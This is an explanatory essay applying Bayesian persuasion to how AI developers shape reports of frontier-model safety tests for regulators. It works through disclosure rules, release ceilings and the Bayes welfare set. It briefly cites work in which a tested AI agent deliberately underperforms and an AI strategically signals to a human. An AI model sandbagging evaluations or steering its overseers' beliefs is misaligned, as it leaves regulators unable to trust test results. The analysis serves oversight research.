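# Bayesian persuasion and the disclosure of frontier AI test results: which beliefs selective reporting can produce

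## The problem: a tested model, a chosen report and a regulator who must decide

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies how a sender can influence a receiver by deciding what the receiver will learn about an uncertain fact. The receiver knows that the sender has a stake in the outcome, takes this into account when updating its beliefs by the rules of probability, and then acts. The wider field, information design, also covers cases with several receivers. Economists have used it to study school grades, rating systems and banking regulators' stress tests.

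The testing of frontier AI models (the most capable ones at a given time) works much like this. A company builds a model, someone tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and someone with a say over its release reads an account of the tests that the company has helped to shape. If the reader is sensible and knows about the company's role, how far can the company still move the reader's beliefs?

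### The parties

The developer owns the model and gains from its release. The evaluator tests the model, and may be a team inside the developer or an outside group such as METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the participating developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The regulator reads the report and permits or blocks release. Powers over release differ by country, so "regulator" here means anyone whose permission the developer needs.

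In the theory, the sender is whoever decides what the report will contain, even if someone else ran the tests. If an independent evaluator tests the model carefully but the developer can cut text from the report before publication, the developer is still at least partly the sender.

This matters in 2026 because developers do hold such rights. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outside readers had to form a view of evidence they could not see.

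### An example with two types of model

A model's type is the fact about it that matters for safety. Suppose there are only two types, safe and hazardous. The prior is the probability a reader gives to each type before any report arrives. Suppose the developer and the regulator share a prior of 0.3 for hazardous and 0.7 for safe. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. A study that could support them would be hard to find, because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the risk of an AI system working against the people meant to control it. A regulator today would have to reach its prior largely by judgement.

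Releasing a safe model is worth 1 to the regulator, releasing a hazardous one costs 9, and blocking is worth 0. If p is the probability that the model is hazardous, release is worth

(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p,

which is negative once p exceeds 0.1. That figure is the release threshold, the highest probability of hazard at which the regulator still permits release. At exactly 0.1 the regulator is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender would like, and on that convention release goes ahead.

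With no report, the regulator's belief stays at the prior of 0.3, where release is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so it blocks release. The developer gets 1 from release and 0 otherwise, whatever the model's type. A real developer would bear some of the losses from a disaster, but leaving them out makes the conflict of interest as strong as possible. To get the model released, the developer must bring the regulator's belief down to 0.1 or below, and it can do this only through the information it provides.

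### Disclosure rules and Bayes's rule

A disclosure rule, which economists call a signal or an information structure, gives the probability of each possible report for each type. It covers how evidence is gathered as well as how the finished document is edited. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a prosecutor shapes the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law then requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. For an AI developer, similar choices would include which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, what counts as a pass and how much detail to publish.

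The developer does not need to know the model's type to adopt such a rule. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, compare the sender to a doctor who does not know a patient's condition but can choose a test of a certain accuracy. The basic theory does require commitment, meaning that the developer binds itself to the rule before it knows the results and cannot afterwards distort or hide an unwelcome one. Bergemann and Morris identify this timing as what separates information design from models in which an informed party chooses its message after learning the truth. Whether developers are ever bound in this way is a serious question about the whole approach, but the case with commitment has to come first because it provides the benchmark.

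Suppose a reporting rule has two possible reports, "no concern" and "concern". A safe model gets "no concern" with probability 0.9, and a hazardous model gets it with probability 0.2. The regulator knows the rule and reads "no concern". By Bayes's rule, its new probability that the model is hazardous, called the posterior, is the prior probability of hazard times the probability that a hazardous model gets this report, divided by the overall probability of the report.

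P(hazardous | "no concern") = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.087

That is under the threshold, so the regulator permits release. After "concern", the posterior is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.774, and the regulator blocks it.

Before anyone has seen the report, the regulator's belief has a 0.69 probability of ending up at 0.087 and a 0.31 probability of ending up at 0.774. This list of posteriors and their probabilities is the belief distribution. Its average is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3, which equals the prior, as it would with any other choice of numbers. Economists call the requirement that the average posterior equal the prior Bayes plausibility.

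The regulator's belief depends on the rule for choosing a report, and very little on the report's wording. The table compares five such rules for the same model and regulator. Under each rule, a model can get one of two reports, and "no concern" is the better one.

| Disclosure rule | Chance of "no concern" if safe | Chance of "no concern" if hazardous | Posterior after "no concern" | How often release follows | Regulator's expected payoff |
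|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same report for every model | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Fairly strict | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.087 | 69% | 0.09 |
| At the limit | 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 70% | 0 |
| Too lax | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0% | 0 |

Between the last two rows, hazardous models get the good report only slightly more often, but releases fall from 70 percent to none. A developer who loosens the rule too far fails to persuade the regulator, who understands the lax rule, discounts its good reports and blocks every model. These results depend on the regulator knowing the rule. A regulator who mistook a "no concern" report under the lax rule for one under the fairly strict rule would permit release and lose 0.18 on average (0.63 gained on safe models, 0.81 lost on hazardous ones).

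### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of what selective reporting "can do" tend to conflate three questions. These have different answers, and a regulator may care about one but not another.

*Which belief distributions are possible?* The answer depends on arithmetic, not on anyone's motives. The regulator's posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so no rule can leave the regulator at 0.05 after every report. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this condition, called Bayes plausibility, is the only restriction on which distributions are possible. If a belief distribution averages to the prior, some disclosure rule produces it.

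The developer would choose the rule that secures release most often. Bergemann and Morris recommend first finding every outcome the sender could bring about, then asking which one the sender would like best. The sender often does best by revealing only part of what it knows. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge convicts 60 percent, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed it. The AI developer also has a better rule than any in the table, one that wins release more than 70 percent of the time.

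The developer's overall release rate is an average over safe and hazardous models, so it can hide large differences in how often each type is released. Full disclosure and the rule at the limit both lead to release 70 percent of the time, so a developer who cares only about that rate has no reason to prefer either. Under full disclosure, no hazardous model is released. Under the rule at the limit, about 23 percent of hazardous models are released and a tenth of safe models are blocked, and the regulator's expected payoff is zero, compared with 0.70 under full disclosure.

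In economics, a type's interim payoff is its expected payoff after the type is settled but before the report is drawn. Since the developer gets 1 from any release, a type's interim payoff in this example is the probability that a model of that type is released. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) study which lists of interim payoffs, one for each type, a disclosure rule can produce. Their types are kinds of people, such as loan applicants under a credit rating or consumers under an algorithm that recommends prices, and their concern is who gains and who loses. The same mathematics applies to kinds of model. Interim payoffs also describe the position of a developer who picks a rule after learning that its model is hazardous, for whom an average over both types is of little use.

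Doval and Smolin point out that it is easy to go wrong when moving between the overall view and the view by type. Posteriors average to the prior only when the type is not fixed. For a given type, they move toward the truth on average. Under the fairly strict rule above, the regulator's average posterior is about 0.64 if the model is hazardous and about 0.16 if it is safe. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives the prior of 0.3 again. So a developer with a hazardous model does have something to fear from an informative report, even though reporting cannot shift beliefs on average across types.

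### Where the theory came from

The central mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than the name. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, whose book on the subject appeared in 1995, studied two players who repeatedly play the same zero-sum game when only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player's early moves don't directly affect the long-run average payoff, so they matter only for the information they reveal. As Kamenica and Gentzkow observe, this makes the problem equivalent to choosing a signal. Aumann and Maschler solved it with a geometric construction they called concavification, which economists still use.

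In 2010, Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal worked out optimal disclosure under particular assumptions about what the two sides want and what alternatives the receiver has. Kamenica and Gentzkow allowed any preferences and any finite set of types. Their paper had circulated as a working paper since 2009, and its publication in 2011 led to a large literature. Bergemann and Morris then placed the one-receiver problem inside a general theory with many players, who may hold information of their own. They also pointed out that the theory is useful when no real designer exists, because an analyst can consider every possible information structure and find limits on the outcome that hold whatever the players know. This second use may be more valuable to a regulator who does not know how a developer arrived at its report.

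Very little of this has reached AI evaluation. The three papers below apply Bayesian persuasion to AI, but none deals with a company reporting on its own product. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a human the sender and an AI system the receiver, hoping to steer the system through the information it receives. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) make the AI the sender and the human the receiver. The AI sees a string of bits that the human has to guess, and its objective is to maximize the number of guesses of 1. They prove that when the AI uses its best signalling scheme, the human's expected number of correct guesses is at most one and a half times what the prior alone would give. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to measure how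 persuasive language models are.

Work on evaluations comes closer to this problem. One application in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) has a fixed evaluation and a policy that sets the probability that the raw score becomes public, but the strategic party is the AI agent under test, which can perform below its real ability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates model providers and a regulator. It lists a rule that exposes internal test results to the public as a possible study, but does not work through that case. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) treats AI as a market in which suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores and under-report safety risks. That conflict of interest matches the one here, but the suppliers' audience is buyers rather than a regulator. The closest theoretical match may be *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*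 (2026), which is motivated by drug trials and lets the sender run extra experiments in private and hide the bad results.

No published work appears to fully apply the theory to a developer, a test and a regulator. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is "a lot of room for game-theoretic modelling of AI evaluations" and lists information design among the methods worth trying. For now, anyone applying the theorems to an AI release has to work out how they fit the case and defend the assumptions involved.

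## What is possible when the disclosure rule is binding

Suppose the developer can pick any disclosure rule but is then bound by it, as the basic theory requires. The 2009 version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper makes this free choice explicit by letting the prosecutor choose any investigation. Clinical trials come fairly close to having a binding rule, because major medical journals only consider trials that were registered before any patients enrolled.

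Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much under a binding rule as in any other form of communication with the same receiver. The results in this section are therefore useful as upper limits. If a developer cannot achieve a given release rate with a binding rule, it also cannot achieve that rate when it can go back on its rule.

### Which belief distributions a rule can produce

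With two types, a few lines of algebra prove Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction on belief distributions.

Let m be the prior probability of hazard. Under a given rule, a hazardous model gets report i with probability hᵢ and a safe model gets it with probability sᵢ. The regulator then sees report i with probability wᵢ = m hᵢ + (1 − m) sᵢ and, by Bayes's rule, reaches the posterior qᵢ = m hᵢ / wᵢ, which gives wᵢqᵢ = m hᵢ. The hᵢ sum to 1 because each hazardous model gets exactly one report. The wᵢqᵢ therefore sum to m, so the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior.

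The proof in the other direction starts from the beliefs that a sender would like to produce and recovers a rule that produces them. Take any posteriors qᵢ and weights wᵢ that average to m, and define

hᵢ = wᵢqᵢ / m and sᵢ = wᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (1 − m).

The hᵢ sum to 1 because the wᵢqᵢ sum to m, and the sᵢ sum to 1 because the wᵢ(1 − qᵢ) sum to 1 − m, so these numbers form a proper disclosure rule. Under this rule, report i appears with probability m hᵢ + (1 − m) sᵢ = wᵢqᵢ + wᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = wᵢ, and the posterior after it is m hᵢ / wᵢ = qᵢ, as intended.

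Suppose the developer wants the regulator's probability that a model is hazardous to be 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. These average to the prior of 0.3, so some disclosure rule can produce them. Under the formulas, the developer issues the reassuring report for 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/6 of hazardous models and 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 9/14 of safe ones. No rule can produce 0.1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, because those average to 0.25.

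The same proposition shows that the developer needs at most two reports, one for each action the regulator can take. If several reports all lead the regulator to permit release, the developer can replace them with a single recommendation to release. The regulator's belief after the merged report is a weighted average of its beliefs after the originals, all of which are 0.1 or lower, so the regulator still permits release. Publishing more detailed results would therefore not make release more likely than the best two-report rule does, although readers with other decisions to make might value the detail.

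### Finding the best rule

It remains to choose among the distributions that average to 0.3. Concavification, Aumann and Maschler's construction, does this with a graph.

The graph plots the developer's payoff against the regulator's posterior, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the running example, the payoff is 1 for posteriors up to and including 0.1 and 0 for higher ones. If the developer discloses nothing, the posterior stays at the prior of 0.3 and the developer's payoff is 0.

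If a rule produces only two posteriors, one on each side of the prior, a straight line can be drawn between their points on the graph. The line's height at the prior is the developer's expected payoff. Under full disclosure, the line runs from height 1 at belief 0 to height 0 at belief 1, so the expected payoff is 0.7. The rule that produces 0.1 and 0.5 equally often has an expected payoff of 0.5.

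Imagine drawing every such line. The upper edge of the region they cover, together with the graph itself, is the smallest concave function that never falls below the payoff. Rules with three or more posteriors reach no higher. In the example this function is flat at 1 up to a belief of 0.1, and from there it falls in a straight line to 0:

V(p) = (1 − p) / 0.9 for p of 0.1 or more.

At the prior, V(0.3) = 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/9, or about 0.778. This is the highest release probability that any rule can achieve, against 0.70 under full disclosure and 0 with no disclosure. The falling line meets the payoff graph at 0.1 and at 1, so the best rule produces those two posteriors. For them to average to 0.3, the posterior of 0.1 must occur with probability 7/9 and the posterior of 1 with probability 2/9. The formulas from the proof then give the rule:

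- A safe model gets "no concern" with probability (7/9 × 0.9) / 0.7 = 1.
- A hazardous model gets "no concern" with probability (7/9 × 0.1) / 0.3 = 7/27, or about 0.26.

The regulator gains 0.7 on safe models and loses 0.3 × 7/27 × 9 = 0.7 on hazardous ones, so its expected payoff is zero, the same as with no report. Compared with full disclosure, the developer's disclosure rule raises the probability of release by less than eight percentage points but eliminates the regulator's entire benefit from testing.

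*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) interprets the falling line economically, treating the types as resources, the prior as the stock of each resource, and the heights of the line at its two ends as prices. Here a safe model has a price of 10/9 and a hazardous one a price of 0. A release at a posterior of 0.1 needs nine parts safe to one part hazardous, so each safe model allows 10/9 releases, its own and a ninth of a hazardous one. An extra hazardous model is worth nothing because the developer already has more of them than it can get past the regulator.

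Their approach also gives a quick way to check that a rule is the best one. If a straight line is nowhere below the payoff graph, its height at the prior is an upper limit on the expected payoff from any rule. A rule reaches that limit if all its posteriors lie where the line touches the graph.

Unlike the developer, who wants a belief to go down, Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor wants the judge's belief in guilt, p, to go up. The judge convicts when p is at least 0.5, so the smallest concave function on or above the prosecutor's payoff is 2p until it reaches 1. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, which is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve. The best investigation for the prosecutor clears 4/7 of innocent defendants and points to guilt for the other 3/7 and for everyone who is guilty. Half of those the judge convicts are innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict 70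 percent of the time, the same rate as acquitting everyone.

In both examples the receiver is certain after bad news and indifferent after good news. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is fairly general, and the AI developer's case illustrates why. If some safe models got "concern", the developer could report "no concern" for them instead, which would raise the release rate and make the good report more credible. If the regulator strictly preferred release after "no concern", the developer could give that report to a few more hazardous models and still have them released. Under the developer's best rule, the regulator therefore blocks a model only when it is certain the model is hazardous.

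People may not find or follow such rules exactly, so the figure of 7/9 is better read as an upper bound than as a prediction. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) ran laboratory experiments that varied how far senders could commit and whether receivers could verify the information. Subjects responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, but some senders seemed to ignore it, communicating too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not.

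### The ceilings for any prior and threshold

The same reasoning works for any prior m above a release threshold t. Let R be the overall probability of release. After any report that leads to release, the regulator's probability that the model is safe is at least 1 − t, and after any other report it is at least 0. The average must equal the prior probability of safety, so

1 − m ≥ R(1 − t), and therefore R ≤ (1 − m) / (1 − t).

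For the second ceiling, let H be the probability of release for a hazardous model and S the probability for a safe one. Among released models, the ratio of hazardous to safe can be at most t to 1 − t:

mH / [(1 − m)S] ≤ t / (1 − t).

Since S cannot exceed 1,

H ≤ [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − m) / m].

A single rule reaches both ceilings by assigning "no concern" to every safe model and to exactly this fraction of hazardous ones. The table keeps the prior at 0.3 and varies the threshold, which depends on how much the regulator stands to lose.

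| Release threshold | Loss from releasing a hazardous model, if releasing a safe one gains 1 | Highest overall chance of release | Highest chance of release for a hazardous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 70.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 77.8% | 25.9% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 87.5% | 58.3% |

Between the top row and the third, the overall release rate rises by only seven points, while the rate for hazardous models grows elevenfold. It would therefore be hard to tell a cautious regulator from a much less cautious one by the overall release rate alone. The regulator with a threshold of 0.20 has preferences closer to the developer's, and it gets a less informative report. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this can happen generally, because a sender may need to provide less information when the receiver is easier to persuade.

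The ceiling on hazardous models also follows from a bound that D. Kerridge published in 1963 on how often Bayesian inference misleads. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a short proof. If a hypothesis is true, the probability that testing ends with its posterior at p or lower is at most p / (1 − p) times the prior odds against it. When "hazardous" is the true hypothesis and p is 0.1, the bound is 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27.

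Kerridge's bound holds whatever rule the tester uses for deciding when to stop. A developer could keep testing until the accumulated evidence lowered the regulator's probability that the model is hazardous to 0.1, then submit its report. If the regulator sees every run, this will work for at most 7 in 27 hazardous models, and testing of the others would never end. Repeated testing can get past the bound only if the developer can leave out the runs that went badly and the regulator does not allow for it.

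Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, trace bounds of this type to an elementary fact: a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches K or higher with probability at most 1/K. Here the quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is for a safe model than for a hazardous one. It averages at most 1 across the reports that a hazardous model might get. To lower the regulator's odds of hazard from 3:7 to 1:9, a report needs a likelihood ratio of 27/7, so a hazardous model gets a report that strong with probability at most 7/27.

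### What no rule can do

Because posteriors average to the prior, no rule can make readers more confident of safety on average. Under the developer's best rule, their confidence falls by 0.2 with probability 7/9 and rises by 0.7 with probability 2/9, so the expected change is zero.

Hart and Rinott (2020) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that if the model is hazardous, the chance that the regulator ends up at a posterior probability of hazard q is q/m times the chance before the type is known, where m is the prior. Posteriors below the prior become less likely and those above it more likely, which is worse for the developer. For example, a posterior of 0.1 is a third of the prior, so its probability falls from 7/9 to 7/27 when the model is hazardous.

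A single report can still mislead. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, imagine a woman who thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her die is loaded to land on five one time in five. If the die is loaded, there is an 80 percent chance that one throw will show another number and lower her estimate to about 0.096. But averaged over all possible throws of the loaded die, her estimate rises slightly, to 0.1006. I. J. Good had published a stronger result in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

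The die often misleads, but only slightly, and a disclosure rule could do the same. Setting t to 0.29 in the second ceiling gives 0.95, so a developer could give 95 percent of hazardous models a report that lowers the regulator's estimate from 0.30 to 0.29. That reduction would not help the developer win release. Reports that mislead more must be rarer, and no hazardous model can get a report that lowers the estimate to zero.

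When the prior lies above the threshold, a disclosure rule also cannot falsely reassure the regulator about every hazardous model. If every hazardous model got a report that led to release, at least 30 percent of the models with such reports would be hazardous. The regulator would know that this share is above the threshold and would not release them.

That protection covers hazardous models as a group, however, and may not extend to a particular kind of hazard. Suppose the prior of 0.3 consists of 0.25 for a hazard that the developer tests for and 0.05 for one that it leaves untested. The rule gives "concern" to models with the tested hazard and "no concern" to all others. After "no concern", the probability of hazard is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.067, and the regulator permits release. Every model with the untested hazard is therefore released, although these are only a sixth of all hazardous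 models, well within the ceiling. The developer could do this with any kind of hazard whose prior probability is at most 0.3 × 7/27, or about 0.078. Hart and Rinott give a similar warning about groups of states. In their example, the group contains two of three equally likely states, and when a particular one of those two is the true state, the group's average posterior probability is 0.657, below its prior of 0.667.

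### When disclosure helps the developer

If the prior is at or below 0.1, the regulator permits release without a report, and the developer can do no better than stay silent. At any higher prior below 1, some disclosure rule helps the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two conditions that together guarantee the sender gains. First, there must be some belief that the sender would want to share if it held that belief. Second, the receiver must strictly prefer one action at the prior. Both conditions hold at a prior of 0.3. A favorable report can win release, and an unfavorable one does not hurt the developer, because the regulator would have blocked the model anyway.

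A different decision would give the developer different incentives. Disclosure never helps the sender when its payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, and full disclosure is best when the payoff is strictly convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a lobbying group that funds a study for a politician, who will choose a policy between 0 and 1 to match the evidence. The group wants a weighted mix of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme one. It commissions a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight and no study if it has less than half, so it gains nothing by slanting a study.

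Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that this result is hard to reconcile with the impression that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be unable to commit to reporting results without distortion, or that the real payoff functions may have a different shape from those in the example. For AI, the example suggests that the partly revealing rule depends largely on the regulator's choice being all or nothing. A regulator that could respond with graded restrictions might get a fuller report, or none at all.

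### Ties, and a regulator that sets a stricter threshold

The best rule gives the regulator a posterior of exactly 0.1, where it is indifferent, and works only if the regulator then permits release. Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt this convention partly because it ensures that a best rule exists. If the regulator blocked at 0.1 instead, there would be no best rule, because the developer could always aim a little closer to 0.1 from below. The developer would still lose almost nothing. Aiming for 0.099 leads to release with probability 0.7 / 0.901, or 77.7 percent, compared with 77.8 percent under the convention.

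Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a general version. How the receiver breaks ties does not affect the sender's payoff if there are finitely many types or actions, the prior gives every type positive probability, and each action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief. Release is the only best choice when the model is certainly safe, and blocking is when it is certainly hazardous, so the developer's value stays at 7/9.

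Ties can matter when the receiver values two actions equally and the sender does not. Lipnowski and colleagues alter the courtroom example so that the judge can impose either life imprisonment or the death penalty and sees them as equivalent, while the prosecutor would prefer an acquittal to an execution. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, the prosecutor's best investigation is worth 0.5. The same investigation is worth −0.5 if the judge breaks ties the other way, and the prosecutor would then do better to reveal nothing. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the regulator saw no difference between release without conditions and release on terms the developer considered worse than a ban.

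In the main example, the regulator gains almost nothing by blocking when it is indifferent, but it would gain a lot by committing to a stricter threshold. Suppose it could commit in advance to block any model with a probability of hazard above 0.05. The developer's best rule would then put the posterior at 0.05 and win release 73.7 percent of the time. Each release at that posterior is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the regulator, so its expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.37, while the developer's probability of release falls by only four percentage points. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the extreme case, in which the receiver commits to the sender's worst outcome unless it is certain of the truth, which forces full disclosure. Such a threat is hard to keep. If a report left the probability of hazard at 0.07, the regulator would have to block a model that it would be better off releasing, and a developer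 that expected it to give way would go back to aiming for 0.1.

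## What each type of model can gain: the Bayes welfare set

The developer can get at most 7/9 of all models released, and at most 7/27 of hazardous ones. A regulator may also want to know which combinations of release rates are possible, such as whether a disclosure rule could lead it to release a quarter of hazardous models while blocking half of the safe ones. Answering this requires the whole set of pairs of release probabilities, one for each type, that disclosure rules can produce.

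*Information Payoffs* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) characterised this set and called its members interim payoff profiles. The revised version, *Persuasion and Welfare* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), renamed the set the Bayes welfare set. The new name suits types that are people, who benefit from a higher payoff. In AI release the payoffs belong to the developer, so high "welfare" for a hazardous model means regulation has failed. Doval and Smolin do not apply their theorems to AI release, but the running example is small enough to work through by hand.

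### Adjusting the payoff for the type

Concavification uses the belief distribution across all types, whereas an interim payoff depends on how often each posterior arises for one type alone. Doval and Smolin keep the overall distribution and change the payoff to make up for the difference:

truth-adjusted payoff = (posterior probability of the type / prior probability of the type) × payoff.

This works because of the reweighting that Hart and Rinott describe. Written for a single report, it is

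P(report | type) = P(report) × (posterior probability of the type / prior probability of the type).

A type's interim payoff is the sum, over all reports, of P(report | type) times the payoff. If we replace P(report | type) with the right-hand side, this becomes the sum of P(report) times the truth-adjusted payoff, which is an average over all reports, whatever the model's type.

We can check this with the fairly strict rule from the first table. Its "no concern" report has an overall probability of 0.69 and leaves the posterior at 0.087. For a hazardous model, the adjusted payoff after this report is 0.087 / 0.3, or 0.29. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.2, the rule's release rate for hazardous models. For a safe model, the adjusted payoff is 0.913 / 0.7, or about 1.304, and multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.9, the release rate for safe models.

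Doval and Smolin describe the prior as a budget. Hazardous models make up 0.3 of the total, and a rule spreads them across the possible beliefs. The regulator willingly permits release when it believes the probability that a model is hazardous is close to zero, but very few hazardous models can benefit because very few are assigned that belief.

Doval and Smolin trace the identity to a 2016 paper by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara about senders and receivers who start with different priors. In those terms, the interim payoff of a hazardous model is the payoff a developer would expect if it were already certain of the hazard and faced a regulator who still put its probability at 0.3.

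### The slice at the prior

The ordinary method now applies to a single type. A hazardous model's adjusted payoff is p / 0.3 for beliefs up to 0.1, where it reaches 1/3, and zero for higher beliefs. The smallest concave function above this payoff falls in a straight line from 1/3 at a belief of 0.1 to 0 at a belief of 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 1/3 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/27, the same ceiling as before.

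Doval and Smolin plot the adjusted payoffs of all types on one graph. With two types, the graph has three dimensions: the belief, the safe model's adjusted payoff and the hazardous model's adjusted payoff. The graph's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph. By Theorem 1, the Bayes welfare set is the slice of this hull where the belief equals the prior.

The proof uses the probabilities in any belief distribution as weights for averaging points on the graph. The beliefs average to the prior, so the averaged point lies in the slice, and the adjusted payoffs average to the interim payoffs. Conversely, any point in the slice comes from weights under which the beliefs average to the prior. These weights define a belief distribution, and some disclosure rule produces it.

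In the release example the graph consists of two line segments. For beliefs up to 0.1, it runs from (0, 10/7, 0) to (0.1, 9/7, 1/3). For higher beliefs both payoffs are zero, and it runs along the belief axis to (1, 0, 0). The hull of two such segments is a tetrahedron, and cutting it at a belief of 0.3 leaves a triangle. Its corners, with the safe model's release probability first, are:

- (0, 0), which the developer gets by staying silent.
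- (1, 0), from full disclosure. The beliefs 0 and 1 have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.7 × 10/7 = 1.
- (1, 7/27), from the developer's best rule. The beliefs 0.1 and 1 have weights 7/9 and 2/9, and 7/9 × 9/7 = 1, while 7/9 × 1/3 = 7/27.

S and H are again the release probabilities of safe and hazardous models. The triangle contains every pair with S between 0 and 1 and H between 0 and 7S/27. If the regulator blocks half of the safe models, it can release at most 7/54 of the hazardous ones, or about 13 percent.

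The regulator's expected payoff is 0.7S − 2.7H, which is zero on the sloping edge and positive below it. The triangle therefore contains exactly the pairs that leave the regulator no worse off than if it blocked everything. The edge is included because the regulator permits release when it is indifferent, at 0.1. If it blocked there instead, the set would lose the edge, except for the corner at (0, 0), but keep every pair below it. Doval and Smolin show that such gaps disappear if the set includes every way the observer could break ties.

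### Asking about other decisions

The same method works for any decision that depends on whether the regulator's posterior belief falls in a given range. If the payoff is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, a type's interim payoff is the probability that the regulator's posterior belief about a model of that type falls in the range.

Suppose the regulator opens an investigation whenever the probability of hazard reaches 0.5. At least half of the models it investigates must then be hazardous, so the investigation rate for safe models is at most 3/7 of the rate for hazardous ones. The attainable pairs again form a triangle, with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3/7, 1).

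A developer that wants to avoid investigation can reach (0, 0) by saying nothing, because silence leaves the belief at the prior of 0.3. The developer has to produce evidence to meet a threshold that the prior doesn't meet, like the one for release. But if an investigation starts only when the belief reaches a trigger above the prior, the regulator has to produce the evidence, and a developer that controls the reporting can keep the belief from ever reaching that trigger.

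### When the types' best outcomes conflict

At the corner (1, 7/27), both types get the most they could get under any rule. This doesn't always hold in other examples, because each type's maximum may require a different belief distribution, and a single rule can produce only one.

Doval and Smolin give an example with two equally likely types of seller in an online marketplace, one of higher quality. A seller earns nothing if buyers think the probability of higher quality is below 1/3, earns 1/2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and earns 1 if it is at least 2/3. An AI regulator that could block a model, permit a restricted release or permit a full release might create similar payoffs.

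Full disclosure gives the better seller its maximum payoff of 1 and the worse seller 0. The worse seller does best when buyers' belief is 1/3 half the time and 2/3 the other half, which gives it an expected payoff of 2/3 and the better seller 5/6. No rule gives the worse seller 2/3 and the better seller 1. The worse seller gets 2/3 only under a rule that sometimes leaves buyers' belief at 1/3, and the better seller gets the report that produces this belief a third of the time, which keeps its expected payoff below 1.

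The two sellers also can't both earn 1, because buyers would have to put the probability of higher quality at 2/3 or more after every report, and that probability must average 1/2 across reports. The adjusted payoff gives the same answer. At a belief of 2/3, the probability that the seller is the worse type has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, which scales the worse seller's payoff of 1 down to 2/3.

The conflict can also arise without thresholds. In another example, Doval and Smolin consider consumers who want a third party to stay as uncertain as possible about their type. The third party starts 70 percent sure that a consumer is type A, and a consumer loses the square of the distance between the third party's belief and 1/2. Type A consumers prefer silence, under which they lose 0.04. Type B consumers prefer a rule that identifies some type A consumers and leaves the third party's belief at 1/2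 for everyone else. Under that rule, type B consumers lose nothing, but type A consumers lose an average of 1/7, or about 0.14.

Some combinations of payoffs also require more detailed reports. In the marketplace, the worse seller can get 0.6 and the better one 0.9 only if the rule uses three different reports. Doval and Smolin note that a rule never needs more reports than the observer has actions, so two are enough for every pair of payoffs in the release triangle.

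### The frontier and the regulator's aims

A profile is on the frontier of the set if no other profile is better for every type. Theorem 2 reduces finding the frontier to a series of ordinary persuasion problems, one for each choice of nonnegative weights on the types. In each problem, the payoff function is the weighted sum of the types' adjusted payoffs, which can be concavified in the usual way. Every frontier profile solves one of these problems, and every solution is on the frontier. This is because the set is convex, and any point on the frontier of a convex set maximises some weighted sum.

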